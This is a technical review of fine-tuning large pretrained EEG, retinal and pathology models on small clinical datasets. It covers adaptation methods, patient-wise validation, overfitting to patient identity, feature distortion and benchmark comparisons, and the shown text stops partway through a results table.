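# Fine-tuning large pretrained models on small clinical and neural datasets: overfitting, leakage and external validation

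## What does it mean to fine-tune a large model on a small clinical dataset?

Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large body of data and training it further on a smaller, labelled set for a particular task, which in medicine is usually diagnosis or prognosis. A typical project starts with a network trained on thousands of hours of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers then train the network on recordings from, say, 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people until it separates the two groups. Others do the same with brain scans, photographs of the retina, slides of tumour tissue or the text of hospital records.

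A network with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) normally needs many labelled examples, which hospitals rarely have. With pretraining, the network does most of its learning on unlabelled data, so fine-tuning on the 65 people will hopefully require only a small adjustment.

A model built for this kind of reuse is called a foundation model, a term that spread from Stanford. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, follows Stanford in defining it as a model trained on broad data, generally without human labels, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

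### Pretraining without labels

The most common way to pretrain a model on EEG is masked reconstruction, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the data. In *CBraMod*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) split each 30-second sample from 19 electrodes into 570 one-second patches, hid a random half of them, and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the hidden signal. Because the hidden signal is the training target, no neurologist has to annotate the recordings.

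Pretraining methods differ in what the network has to predict. In *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024) could not get training to converge when the network predicted the raw signal, because EEG is so noisy. Their model, LaBraM, instead predicts which entry in a learned codebook each hidden patch belongs to, and the codebook preserves the patch's frequency content. Most recent pathology models use self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network, often on altered or partly hidden versions of the same image.

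The useful product of any pretraining recipe is an encoder, a network that turns each patch of signal or image into a list of numbers called features. Pretraining has succeeded if those features make later tasks easier, which a falling reconstruction error does not guarantee. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained ten enlarged versions of LaBraM and tracked one model whose pretraining error kept dropping from the 29th pass through the data to the 49th, while its average score on 23 later tasks fell by two percentage points.

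### Linear probe, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Researchers have three main ways to adapt an encoder to a diagnosis, which differ in how many parameters they learn from the labelled patients. The EEG model REVE-Base is a convenient example. It has 22 layers, a width of 512 (the number of features it computes for each patch) and 69 million parameters, according to *EEGDash Corpus* (2026).

A linear probe leaves every pretrained weight frozen and trains only a linear classifier on the features. If the researchers first average the features over all patches, a classifier for a yes-or-no diagnosis has 513 parameters (512 weights and one constant). Papers also call linear probing "head-only" training, although a head can be larger than one linear layer.

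Averaging features across patches discards useful information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned EEG models on ten datasets. Every model scored lower when frozen, but much of the shortfall came from averaging, and every frozen model improved when the classifier received all the patches separately. Without averaging, however, a linear probe can be large. LaBraM's smallest version computes 200 features for each of up to 256 patches, so the probe can have 51,200 weights per class.

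LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who designed it for language models. Take one weight matrix W inside the network, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and replaces it with

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number such as 4. Only A and B change in training. B starts at zero, so on the first step the model behaves exactly as it did after pretraining.

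W holds d × k numbers, while B and A together hold r × (d + k). In REVE-Base, a single 512 × 512 attention matrix has 262,144 weights, and at rank 4 its LoRA matrices have 4,096, or 1.6% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of the 22 layers gives 180,224 trainable numbers, about 0.26% of the model. The reduction is smaller in narrower networks. At LaBraM's smallest width of 200, the rank-4 matrices have 4% as many weights as the matrix they modify.

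Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, 69 million in this case, usually along with a new classifier on top. It often gives the best score on the task. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* notes that it requires enough labelled data to prevent overfitting, and that pathology groups often keep their encoders frozen for this reason.

Restricting the update hardly reduces accuracy on text. Hu and colleagues adapted a language model of 355 million parameters by training 0.8 million, and it averaged 89.0 over eight language benchmarks, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. But most of those benchmarks have thousands of labelled examples, so the result may not hold with 65 patients.

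### The models that recur

Four EEG models recur in this literature. The oldest, *BIOT* (2023), is a network for several kinds of body signal, including EEG and ECG, that tolerates missing channels and recordings of different lengths. LaBraM followed in 2024, in three sizes. *MAGE* (2026) notes that only the smallest has publicly available weights, so clinical papers that fine-tune the original LaBraM almost always use this 5.8-million-parameter version. CBraMod processes relations between electrodes and relations over time in separate parts of the network, and was pretrained on the archive of Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. *REVE* (El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues, 2025) encodes each electrode's three-dimensional position so that one model can accept almost any cap, which let the team pool data from 92 sources.

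The standard example of a large pretrained model for the eye is RETFound, which a team at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London published in 2023. It learned by reconstructing masked parts of photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina.

Pathology encoders include Phikon, UNI, Virchow and Atlas. A digitised tissue slide has billions of pixels, too many to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles. The encoder turns each tile into features, and a second, much smaller network combines the features from all the tiles into one answer for the slide.

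| Model | Input | Parameters | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | EEG and other body signals | 3.2 million | 58,021 hours |
| LaBraM | EEG | 5.8, 46 or 369 million | about 2,500 hours from some 20 datasets |
| CBraMod | EEG | 4 to 5 million | just over 9,000 hours, kept from an archive of 27,062 hours and 14,987 people |
| REVE | EEG | 12, 69 or about 400 million | 61,415 hours, 24,274 people |
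| RETFound | retinal images | about 300 million | 1.6 million images |
| Phikon | tissue slides | about 86 million | 43 million tiles from 6,000 slides |
| UNI | tissue slides | about 300 million | 100 million tiles from 100,000 slides |
| Virchow | tissue slides | 632 million | 2 billion tiles from 1.5 million slides, 119,000 patients |
| Atlas | tissue slides | 632 million | 520 million tiles from 1.2 million slides |

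The BIOT figures come from *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 55 EEG foundation models. Published parameter counts vary a little. Liu and colleagues list CBraMod at 4.0 million, while Širca and colleagues list it at 4.88 million.

EEG models are small compared with language models, though they are growing. In this field, "large" means large relative to the number of patients. The largest network in *LaBraM at Scale* has 1.97 billion parameters, and the paper's largest data collection totals 79,910 hours. EEGNet, a compact network that EEG researchers commonly train from scratch as a baseline, has about 3,400 parameters.

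### The labelled datasets

Datasets for fine-tuning are usually far smaller than those for pretraining. The 36 Alzheimer's patients and 29 healthy controls in the opening example are the real numbers from a much-reused public EEG dataset from Thessaloniki. A public seizure dataset from Siena has 14 epilepsy patients. REVE was pretrained on 373 times as many people as the 65 in the Thessaloniki comparison, and full fine-tuning of REVE-Base on that comparison would adjust about a million weights per participant.

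Clinical datasets are hard to enlarge because expert annotation is expensive, privacy rules restrict sharing, and positive cases are a small fraction of most scan archives, according to Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*. EEG data is also hard to collect because someone has to recruit each participant, fit the electrodes and control the setting. Jiang and colleagues put the typical labelled EEG dataset at less than tens of hours.

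Labels are also imperfect. Phuntsho and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may miss up to 30% of lung nodules on chest X-rays, so a model trained on radiologists' readings learns from some of those errors. And because a diagnosis applies to a person, recording an Alzheimer's patient for another hour adds signal without adding another case of the disease.

Yet the same papers often report training sets of many thousands of examples. Networks take short inputs of a fixed length, so researchers cut each recording into windows and label every window with the person's diagnosis. A 13-minute recording yields 195 four-second windows, and 65 such recordings yield 12,675. Overlapping the windows by half nearly doubles the total. Wang and colleagues tested CBraMod on imagined movements of one hand or the other, using 11,988 windows from 25 people. Windows from one person resemble each other,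 so they provide much less evidence about a disease than the same number of patients would. Some groups limit how many windows each person contributes. *LaBraM at Scale* used at most 40 training windows per person and class, which would cut the 12,675 to 2,600.

### Splitting the patients

To find out whether a model works on people it has not learned from, researchers divide the data into three parts.

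- The training set adjusts the weights.
- The validation set guides the choices that training does not make by itself, such as when to stop or how large an update to apply at each step.
- The test set produces the reported score, and should play no part in anything before that.

Wang and colleagues split the 25 people in the hand-movement task into 15 for training, five for validation and five for testing, and kept all of each person's segments in the same group.

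A test set of five patients is very small, but holding out many more would leave too little training data. Researchers usually address this with k-fold cross-validation. With the 65 people and k = 5, they form five groups of 13. They train on four groups (setting aside some of those 52 people for validation), test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. Each person then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on them. The extreme case, leave-one-subject-out, trains 65 models and tests each on one person.

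Cross-validation produces k different models, so its average score describes the training procedure rather than any single model a clinic could install. It also uses only one dataset. External validation is a harder test that evaluates a finished model, unchanged, on patients from another site, period or population.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose cross-validation on the 65 people gives these invented results:

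| | Model output: Alzheimer's | Model output: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's patients | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Healthy controls | 10 | 19 | 29 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers: 30 + 19 = 49 out of 65, or 75.4%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares correct within each group. The model is right for 30 of 36 patients (83.3%, its sensitivity) and 19 of 29 controls (65.5%, its specificity), so its balanced accuracy is 74.4%. This is close to its accuracy of 75.4% because the groups are of similar size. The two measures can differ widely when one group is rare. If seizures fill 1% of the segments in an epilepsy dataset, a program that always outputs "no seizure" has an accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance for two classes. With six classes, chance is about 17%, so a balanced accuracy of 50% would be well above it.

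Both measures depend on a cutoff. Most models output a score, say between 0 and 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 means that any higher score counts as Alzheimer's. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cutoff. It is the fraction of all patient-control pairs in which the patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. With 36 patients and 29 controls there are 1,044 pairs, so if the patient scores higher in 856 of them, the AUROC is 0.82. A model that scores people at random gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every patient above every control gets 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. A model can rank people well even if every risk it predicts is twice as high as it should be.

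### Overfitting

Overfitting is the gap between a model's performance on the patients it trained on and its performance on new ones. If a fully fine-tuned network reaches a balanced accuracy of 98% on its training patients and 74% on new patients, the gap is 24 points. A linear probe on the same data might reach 72% and 70%, a gap of two points. The probe overfits far less but is still the worse classifier, so a wide gap doesn't by itself make a model bad. It does mean that the 98% can't be used to predict how the network will perform on new patients, and that any such claim must rely on the 74%. That figure is itself an estimate, because nobody can test the network on all future patients, and it depends on which patients the researchers held back.

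## Why do large models overfit when patients are few?

A network with 69 million weights can fit the diagnoses of 65 people without learning anything that applies to anyone else. Network size is only part of the explanation. Thousands of segments from a few people hold little information about a disease, and a network can fit the labels by telling the people apart. Fine-tuning can also damage useful features learned in pretraining, which is hard to detect with only a handful of validation patients.

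### Segments from one person are not separate cases

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters, such as pupils within schools, and it applies equally well to segments within patients. Suppose researchers record m segments from each of n people and measure a feature in every segment, such as the strength of the brain's 10 Hz rhythm. The feature varies between people and from one segment to the next within a person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between people. It ranges from 0, when two segments from one person are no more alike than segments from different people, to 1, when the feature has the same value in all of a person's segments.

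Recording more segments averages out only the fluctuation within a person. The variance of the overall mean is

σ² × [ρ/n + (1 − ρ)/(nm)]

where σ² is the total variance. If all nm segments were independent it would be σ²/(nm). The ratio of the two is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of segments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent segments. With 60 patients, 100 segments each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 6,000 segments are equivalent to about 119 independent ones. Recording ten times as long raises that only to 119.9, because it can't exceed the number of patients divided by ρ, which is 120 here. Recruiting 60 more patients and keeping only ten segments from each of the 120 gives 1,200 segments, equivalent to about 218 independent ones.

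This formula is about averages, and a neural network estimates something more complicated. Learning theory gives a similar answer, though. Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, start from a theoretical result that the overfitting gap scales as

1/√n + 1/√(mn)

The first term depends only on the number of people. For 60 patients with 100 segments each, the terms are 0.129 and 0.013, so extra segments can shrink only the smaller term. The formula leaves out constants, so these values are not percentages of accuracy. If differences between people hardly affect a model, the second term can be larger.

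Bomatter and Gouk then tested this on three EEG datasets with more than 1,000 participants each, varying the number of people and the number of segments per person separately. The tasks were to classify hospital recordings as normal or abnormal, classify people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and assign each stretch of a night's recording to one of five sleep stages. They repeated most settings with 25 random subsets of the training data and always tested on people outside the training set.

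Adding more segments from the same people did not substantially improve a convolutional network's detection of abnormal recordings or dementia, but spreading the same total number of segments over more people did. For sleep staging, however, training on 25 people with as many segments as possible matched training on 400 people with five segments each.

A likely reason is that each sleeper passes through several stages in one night and so supplies examples of several classes, whereas each person in the dementia dataset has one diagnosis. Bomatter and Gouk also point out that an EEG can be abnormal for many reasons, from epileptic discharges in one spot to slowing across the whole brain, and a small cohort contains only some of them.

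In all three tasks, accuracy rose steeply between 25 and several hundred participants, then flattened. The paper estimates a gain of roughly 1% from recruiting another 1,600 people. Most EEG studies have been far too small to reach that plateau. Half the datasets in a 2019 review cited by the paper had fewer than 13 participants.

In the same experiments, a pretrained LaBraM given 10 to 20 segments per person did as well on the abnormal recordings as an identical network trained from random weights on 320 segments per person. Pretraining therefore had much the same effect as recording each person for longer. It also helped when there were few participants, except when labelled data were scarcest.

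For a rare disease, the limiting number can be even smaller, because a model learns what the disease looks like only from patients who have it. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of models pretrained on hospital records, found that fine-tuning worsened predictions of ischemic stroke and a fatty liver disease in one hospital database. *FoMoH* suggests that the models may have overfit the few labels, or that pretraining may never have captured those conditions.

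### Recognising the person is enough to fit the labels

Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the training labels, using any feature that helps. When each person has a single label, a network that can tell 52 people in the training set apart can reach zero training error by memorizing each person's diagnosis. The training objective does not penalize this.

Even a linear classifier on an encoder's features can overfit when patients are few. Suppose the encoder computes 512 features and each person's windows form a tight cluster in that space. A linear classifier with 512 weights and a constant can split up to 513 points into two groups in any way, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. It can therefore reproduce the diagnoses of 52 patients, and it could do so just as easily if the diagnoses were shuffled at random.

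*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in three pretrained models, subject identity dominates the frozen features and becomes linearly separable within the first few layers. In LaBraM and CBraMod, some of this identity information is in the smooth background of the EEG spectrum, the steady fall in power from low to high frequencies underneath the brain's rhythms. It makes sense that the models encode identity, since knowing whose recording it is probably helps a network fill in the hidden patches during pretraining.

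*The Identity Trap* also compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on people outside the training set. The two were within one percentage point of each other in 10 of 12 comparisons. This result would be expected if the extra trainable parameters in full fine-tuning went into fitting the people in the training set, although the recordings may have contained no more signs of disease.

Memorising individual patients does not help a model on new patients, but it greatly inflates test scores under a segment-wise split, because the same patients appear in both the training and test sets.

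Fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen this kind of shortcut. In pathology, the corresponding nuisance is the hospital that scanned the slide. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, tissue tiles from five hospitals outside the fine-tuning data grouped by whether they contained cancer (an agreement score of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and no longer by hospital (0.01). This result may not extend to patients, because a hospital can supply both cancerous and normal tissue, while a patient with one diagnosis can't supply both labels.

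### Fine-tuning can distort good features

Full fine-tuning trains a pretrained encoder together with a new classifier, called the head. The encoder has already learned from thousands of hours of data, but the head usually starts from random numbers, so its first predictions are mostly wrong. Training corrects these errors by changing both at once, so the encoder adjusts to a head that has not learned anything yet. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls the result feature distortion and proves that it happens in a simplified, linear network.

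In a toy model of the problem, the right output for a patient is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. The encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has already found the correct values, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies the feature by a number v, so v = 1 would make the model right for every patient. But x₂ is 0 in every training patient, perhaps because it measures a sign that none of them has.

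- A linear probe leaves b₁ and b₂ alone and learns v = 1. It is right for every future patient.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1, which fits the training patients perfectly. With very small steps it ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Since no training patient carries any information about x₂, b₂ stays at 1. A new patient with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gets an output of 0.79 when the right answer is 1.

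Kumar and colleagues proved that distortion occurs even with an infinitesimally small learning rate (the size of each update), though the large early steps that people often blame may well make it worse. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either. In the toy model, v rises from 0 to 0.79, so the output for the new patient is wrong throughout training.

They then tested real networks on ordinary photographs and satellite images, with ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as real photographs after training on sketches. The average accuracies were:

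| Method | Test images like the training images | Test images from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than the linear probe on familiar images but about seven points worse on unfamiliar ones. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, which would make a real evaluation invalid, full fine-tuning scored 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe.

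The theory applies only when the pretrained features are good and the new data are quite different from the training data, and the experiments support both conditions. With a weaker pretrained encoder, full fine-tuning beat the linear probe on unfamiliar animal photographs, 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning also did about ten points better than the probe on a test set that closely matched the training data.

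These datasets had at least 20,000 training images, so distortion does not occur only in small samples. But having few patients should make it worse, because the errors arise in directions that the training data do not cover. A few dozen patients leave many directions uncovered, including some in which new patients at the same hospital vary. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study of image models in which linear probing could outperform full fine-tuning with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

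Full fine-tuning helps some EEG models and harms others. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (Kokate, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a frozen encoder in 109 combinations of model, task and electrode-matching method. Fine-tuning lowered balanced accuracy by more than one point in 28 of them. EEGPT, a 25-million-parameter network, got worse in 19 of 24 combinations, and on one movement task it fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. CBraMod improved in 19 of 25. BENDR improved in all 15, as expected, because its frozen features were at chance.

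Kokate and colleagues attribute the losses to feature distortion. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect because they measured accuracy, not the features. They also used the same fine-tuning learning rate for all the models, and EEGPT might have done better with a smaller one.

### A few validation patients give noisy guidance

Researchers usually keep the version of the model (the checkpoint) that scored best on the validation set. With 13 validation patients, classifying one more patient correctly raises accuracy by 7.7 percentage points.

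Picking the best of many noisy scores also produces a score that is too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a long-run accuracy of 75% and, for simplicity, that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them gets 12 or more of the 13 validation patients right is 93%. The researchers would then see a validation accuracy of at least 92% and choose a checkpoint that is no better than the others. Real checkpoints from one training run tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice.

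In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) measured how much choosing a checkpoint inflates the score on the data used to choose it. They trained small networks to recognise which emotion a film clip had evoked in 15 people, saved 80 checkpoints per run, and split the held-out clips into two pools, one for selecting the checkpoint and the other for testing it. For a graph network, choosing among 80 checkpoints instead of five raised the score on the selection pool by 6.2 points but changed the score on the test pool by −1.2 points (interval −2.7 to 0.3), so essentially none of the improvement carried over to the test pool.

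Searching more checkpoints can help. When Suo and colleagues trained on one recording session, then selected checkpoints and tested on clips from another, the graph network kept 2.8 to 4.5 points of a gain of 8 to 9. But this selection used labels from the test session. When they selected checkpoints on a separate validation session, a longer search brought no clear improvement. The study also used the same people throughout, so it leaves out the added noise of having only a few validation patients.

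Random seeds add more variation. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and in fine-tuning it typically controls the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times across four tasks and found that the starting weights and the example order contributed comparable amounts of variation. Some of Kokate and colleagues' EEG results had a standard deviation of more than eight points across seeds, even though the split of people stayed the same.

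In many clinical studies, the seed also determines which patients go into which fold. *The role of data partitioning* (2025) repeated an EEG cross-validation with several seeds, using different people for validation and testing. One network's median balanced accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 80.5% across four seeds. Accuracy varied much more between folds. With one seed, the middle half of the folds ranged from 69.7% to 89.0%.

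A larger test set does not necessarily reduce the variation between seeds. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of object detection with few training examples, repeated training with three seeds on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. Scores on the dataset with the largest test set (500 images) were among the most variable, while those on the dataset with the smallest (34 images) varied least.

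When patients are few, researchers might do better to do without a validation set. Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, adapted models of tissue slides, retinal images and chest X-rays with 16 or fewer labelled cases per class on average. Adding the validation cases to the training set and using fixed settings improved accuracy more than using those cases to choose settings. Researchers still have to choose the fixed settings somehow, and settings that work on one disease may be poor for another.

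### What the usual remedies change

**Freezing the encoder** prevents fine-tuning from distorting the pretrained features. Any information they contain about patient identity remains, though, and a linear probe on 512 features has enough freedom to memorise 52 people. The model also cannot learn signs of disease that the features lack. In one test in *Brain4FMs* (2026), a benchmark of brain-signal models, the best frozen version reached a validation AUROC of 0.75, while full fine-tuning reached 0.92.

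**LoRA** limits the change to each weight matrix it adapts to a few directions. The pretrained features start out intact, but they can still shift if the head is randomly initialised, so LoRA reduces the possible distortion without preventing it. The model can also still memorise the training data. Even at rank 4, REVE-Base has about 3,500 trainable parameters for each of 52 training patients.

**Training the head first** addresses the cause of the distortion. In the toy model, a linear probe finds v = 1, which brings the error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In one of the photograph datasets, the features moved almost 20 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) attributes this to more accurate predictions when the encoder starts to change and to larger head weights, which let a small change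 in the features alter a prediction. Training the head first does not help if the head has learned to recognise people, because the encoder then starts from that solution.

**A lower learning rate for the encoder** is a simpler way to keep the features close to their starting values, and *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025) describes it as common. When Bomatter and Gouk searched for the best rate for LaBraM on abnormal recordings, they chose 0.000001 for the pretrained network and 0.0001 for the one with random starting weights.

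**Weight decay towards the pretrained weights** adds a penalty to the training objective:

(λ/2) × ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w is the current weights, w₀ the pretrained ones, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls w towards w₀. Ordinary weight decay uses ‖w‖² instead, which pulls the weights towards zero and so away from what the model learned in pretraining. The penalty limits how far a few unusual patients can shift the model, but choosing λ normally requires validation patients. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this when they train a classifier whose starting weights come from text descriptions of each disease. They set λ for each class in inverse proportion to its number of labelled cases, so the pull is strong for a rare disease and weakens as cases accumulate.

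**Augmentation** creates altered copies of the training data, for example by rescaling the signal. Most alterations add data per person without adding people. Bomatter and Gouk tried three methods and found small, inconsistent effects, except that scrambling the timing of the signal's frequency components helped LaBraM on sleep staging but hurt two smaller networks. The harm probably occurs because scrambling destroys the brief waveforms that mark some sleep stages. Bomatter and Gouk suggest designing augmentations that imitate the differences between people. This is difficult in medicine because a slower rhythm might be a harmless individual trait or a sign of disease.

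**Averaging over seeds** can mean averaging scores or averaging predictions. Averaging the scores of several runs gives a steadier estimate of how well the training procedure works. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of four points, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.8. This doesn't improve the model or reduce the uncertainty from testing few patients. Averaging the predictions of several models, known as ensembling, changes the final model and can cancel some of the errors that differ between runs, but not errors that all the runs share, such as those caused by relying on the same misleading feature.

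As a related precaution, *Adaptive Forgetting for Nonstationary Optimization* (2026), an EEG study, draws a new random validation group five times for each test fold and averages the results, so that the score does not depend on a single choice of validation people.

### Why parameter count does not predict overfitting

Parameter count alone does not determine how much a model overfits. Pretraining changes the starting values of the weights but not their number, yet Bomatter and Gouk found that pretrained LaBraM beat the identical network with random starting weights at nearly every training set size. Without pretraining, LaBraM also did worse than two much smaller networks, though on sleep staging part of the gap came from differences in signal preprocessing. With pretraining, it matched or beat them.

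Fine-tuning can also change far fewer weights than the model contains. Shao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DARE-EEG*, pretrained one design at five sizes, from 0.6 to 77.8 million parameters, and tested each on nine people who imagined moving their left or right hand, holding out one person at a time. Balanced accuracy rose from 66.1% for the smallest model to 74.7% for the largest, with most of the gain reached by 14.7 million parameters. The researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained only about 33,500 parameters of the largest model on the labelled data, so the extra size went into better features. A rule of thumb based on total size would have predicted that accuracy would fall with only nine people.

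Model size is also a poor predictor of performance in full fine-tuning. Among the five models that Kokate and colleagues tested, CBraMod, the smallest at 5 million parameters, did best on three of five tasks. BENDR, the largest at 157 million, did best on the smallest clinical group, a depression dataset of 64 people, where it scored 84.0%. The models also differ in design and pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

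## How much does pretraining help when labels are scarce?

Researchers measure the benefit of pretraining in two ways. One is to train the same network from its pretrained weights and again from random weights, so that any difference in score comes from pretraining alone. The other is to compare the pretrained model with what a clinical team would otherwise use, such as a small network trained from scratch or a simple classifier on hand-made features. Pretraining usually looks more valuable in the first comparison, because a large network tends to do badly without it.

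Labels can be scarce because a study has few patients, or because it has many patients but few labelled windows from each. Only a shortage of patients resembles a small clinical study, and most benchmarks don't test that shortage directly.

### Pretrained weights against random weights

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, built EEG-Arena, a benchmark of 30 pretrained EEG models and 25 baselines on 57 tasks from 23 public datasets. For ten of the models, they compared full fine-tuning with training the same architecture from random weights. They ran the comparison on 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data and kept the validation and test sets fixed.

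Pretraining raised the average score by 8.2 points when models were trained on all the data, but by only 0.4 points when they were trained on 2% of it. All ten models gained from pretraining when trained on at least a quarter of the data.

This is surprising, since the main argument for pretraining is that it helps when labels are few. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs a fair amount of labelled data before it can apply general features to a particular task. Both networks may also be close to chance with 2% of the data, which would leave little room for a difference. Full fine-tuning may also be the wrong method with so little data, because it can distort the pretrained features. The result agrees with Bomatter and Gouk's finding that pretraining helped with few participants, except when labelled data were scarcest.

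It is unclear what the 2% result means for a study with few patients, because the main text does not specify whether the smaller training sets had fewer people or only fewer windows. If a dataset has 100 people with 1,000 windows each, a random 2% of the windows still includes about 20 from every person. Most of the tasks also involve classifying imagined movements or sleep stages, for which each person supplies examples of several classes. Only a few are diagnostic, such as detecting epilepsy or migraine.

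EEG-Arena gives clearer evidence on the amount of pretraining data because it pretrained REVE-Base six times, on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG, and changed nothing else. After full fine-tuning, the model pretrained on the most data scored 4.2 points higher on new people than the one pretrained on the least, or about 0.75 points for each doubling of the data. Making the model bigger did not reliably help. REVE-Base did better than the 408-million-parameter REVE-Large on the tasks where the two were compared.

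### Small networks and classical features

EEG-Arena also ranked the pretrained models against baselines designed for EEG, many of them for one kind of task. Pretrained models, including REVE-Base, had the best average ranks, but their advantage was smaller on bipolar recordings, in which each channel is the voltage difference between two electrodes.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the benchmark includes tests both on people who were in the training data and on new people, which can give very different results. For example, when the task was to identify which of two voices a listener was attending to, a small network called ShallowConvNet scored 67.7% on recordings from people in its training data and 49.1%, about chance, on new people.

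EEG-FM-Compass, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has fewer models but always tunes the settings of each one separately. It compares 12 pretrained models with eight baselines on 13 datasets. On seven of these datasets, the best pretrained model and the best baseline had the following balanced accuracies on new people:

| Task | Best baseline | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, four classes | 46.8% | 53.0% |
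| Imagined movement, second dataset | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Imagined movement, third dataset | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| Response to a target, first dataset | 78.5% | 77.3% |
| Response to a target, second dataset | 72.3% | 69.9% |
| Seizure detection | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| Normal or abnormal recording | 81.5% | 81.9% |

Only the first difference is larger than 2.4 points. The table also favors the pretrained models, because it compares the best of 12 pretrained models with the best of eight others. The last result is doubtful for another reason: the pretraining data for the winning model, LUNA, included the abnormal-recording dataset. The best model without that overlap scored 80.5%, a point below the baseline.

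Liu and colleagues also tested adapting models to one new user, where labels are scarce. For the four-class movement task, they trained on fewer than 30 examples per class from that user. A classical method that finds informative combinations of electrodes and then applies a linear classifier reached 60.6%, while the best fully fine-tuned general-purpose model reached 50.3%. However, several pretrained models did well with only 12 examples per class on a task where people look at lights flickering at different frequencies. The paper's explanation is that models learn about regular rhythms, which this task requires, when they are trained to fill in hidden signal.

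In *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?*, Lee, Barmpas and colleagues (2025) tested three pretrained models on five datasets, including memory tasks and sleep staging. They measured a gain of only 0.5% over conventional deep networks, although the pretrained models had millions of parameters and the conventional networks had thousands.

The gains of 0.5% and 8.2 points are compatible. EEG-Arena's 8.2 points is the improvement over the same large network trained from random weights, and such a network often performs worse than a small one, as Bomatter and Gouk found with LaBraM. Much of the benefit of pretraining may therefore come from offsetting the difficulty of training a large network on a small dataset. A clinical team choosing between a pretrained model and EEGNet should expect a gain closer to 0.5%.

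### Diagnoses with few patients

The benchmarks so far consist mostly of tasks in which one person supplies examples of every class. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) focuses on clinical tasks and always tests on new people. It compares three fine-tuned pretrained models (BENDR, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM) with two classical classifiers, a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis. The classical classifiers use hand-made features such as the power in each frequency band and the entropy of the signal.

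The table shows the six diagnoses for which training and test data came from the same datasets. Scores are balanced accuracies, and those with pretraining are averages over five seeds.

| Diagnosis | Training samples | Test samples | Best classical | Best pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | 2,717 | 276 | 72.2% | 83.8% |
| Epilepsy | 1,652 | 389 | 53.1% | 74.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 270 | 153 | 65.8% | 68.7% |
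| Mild traumatic brain injury | 149 | 28 | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Schizophrenia | 63 | 13 | 67.9% | 54.5% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 35 | 11 | 71.7% | 74.0% |

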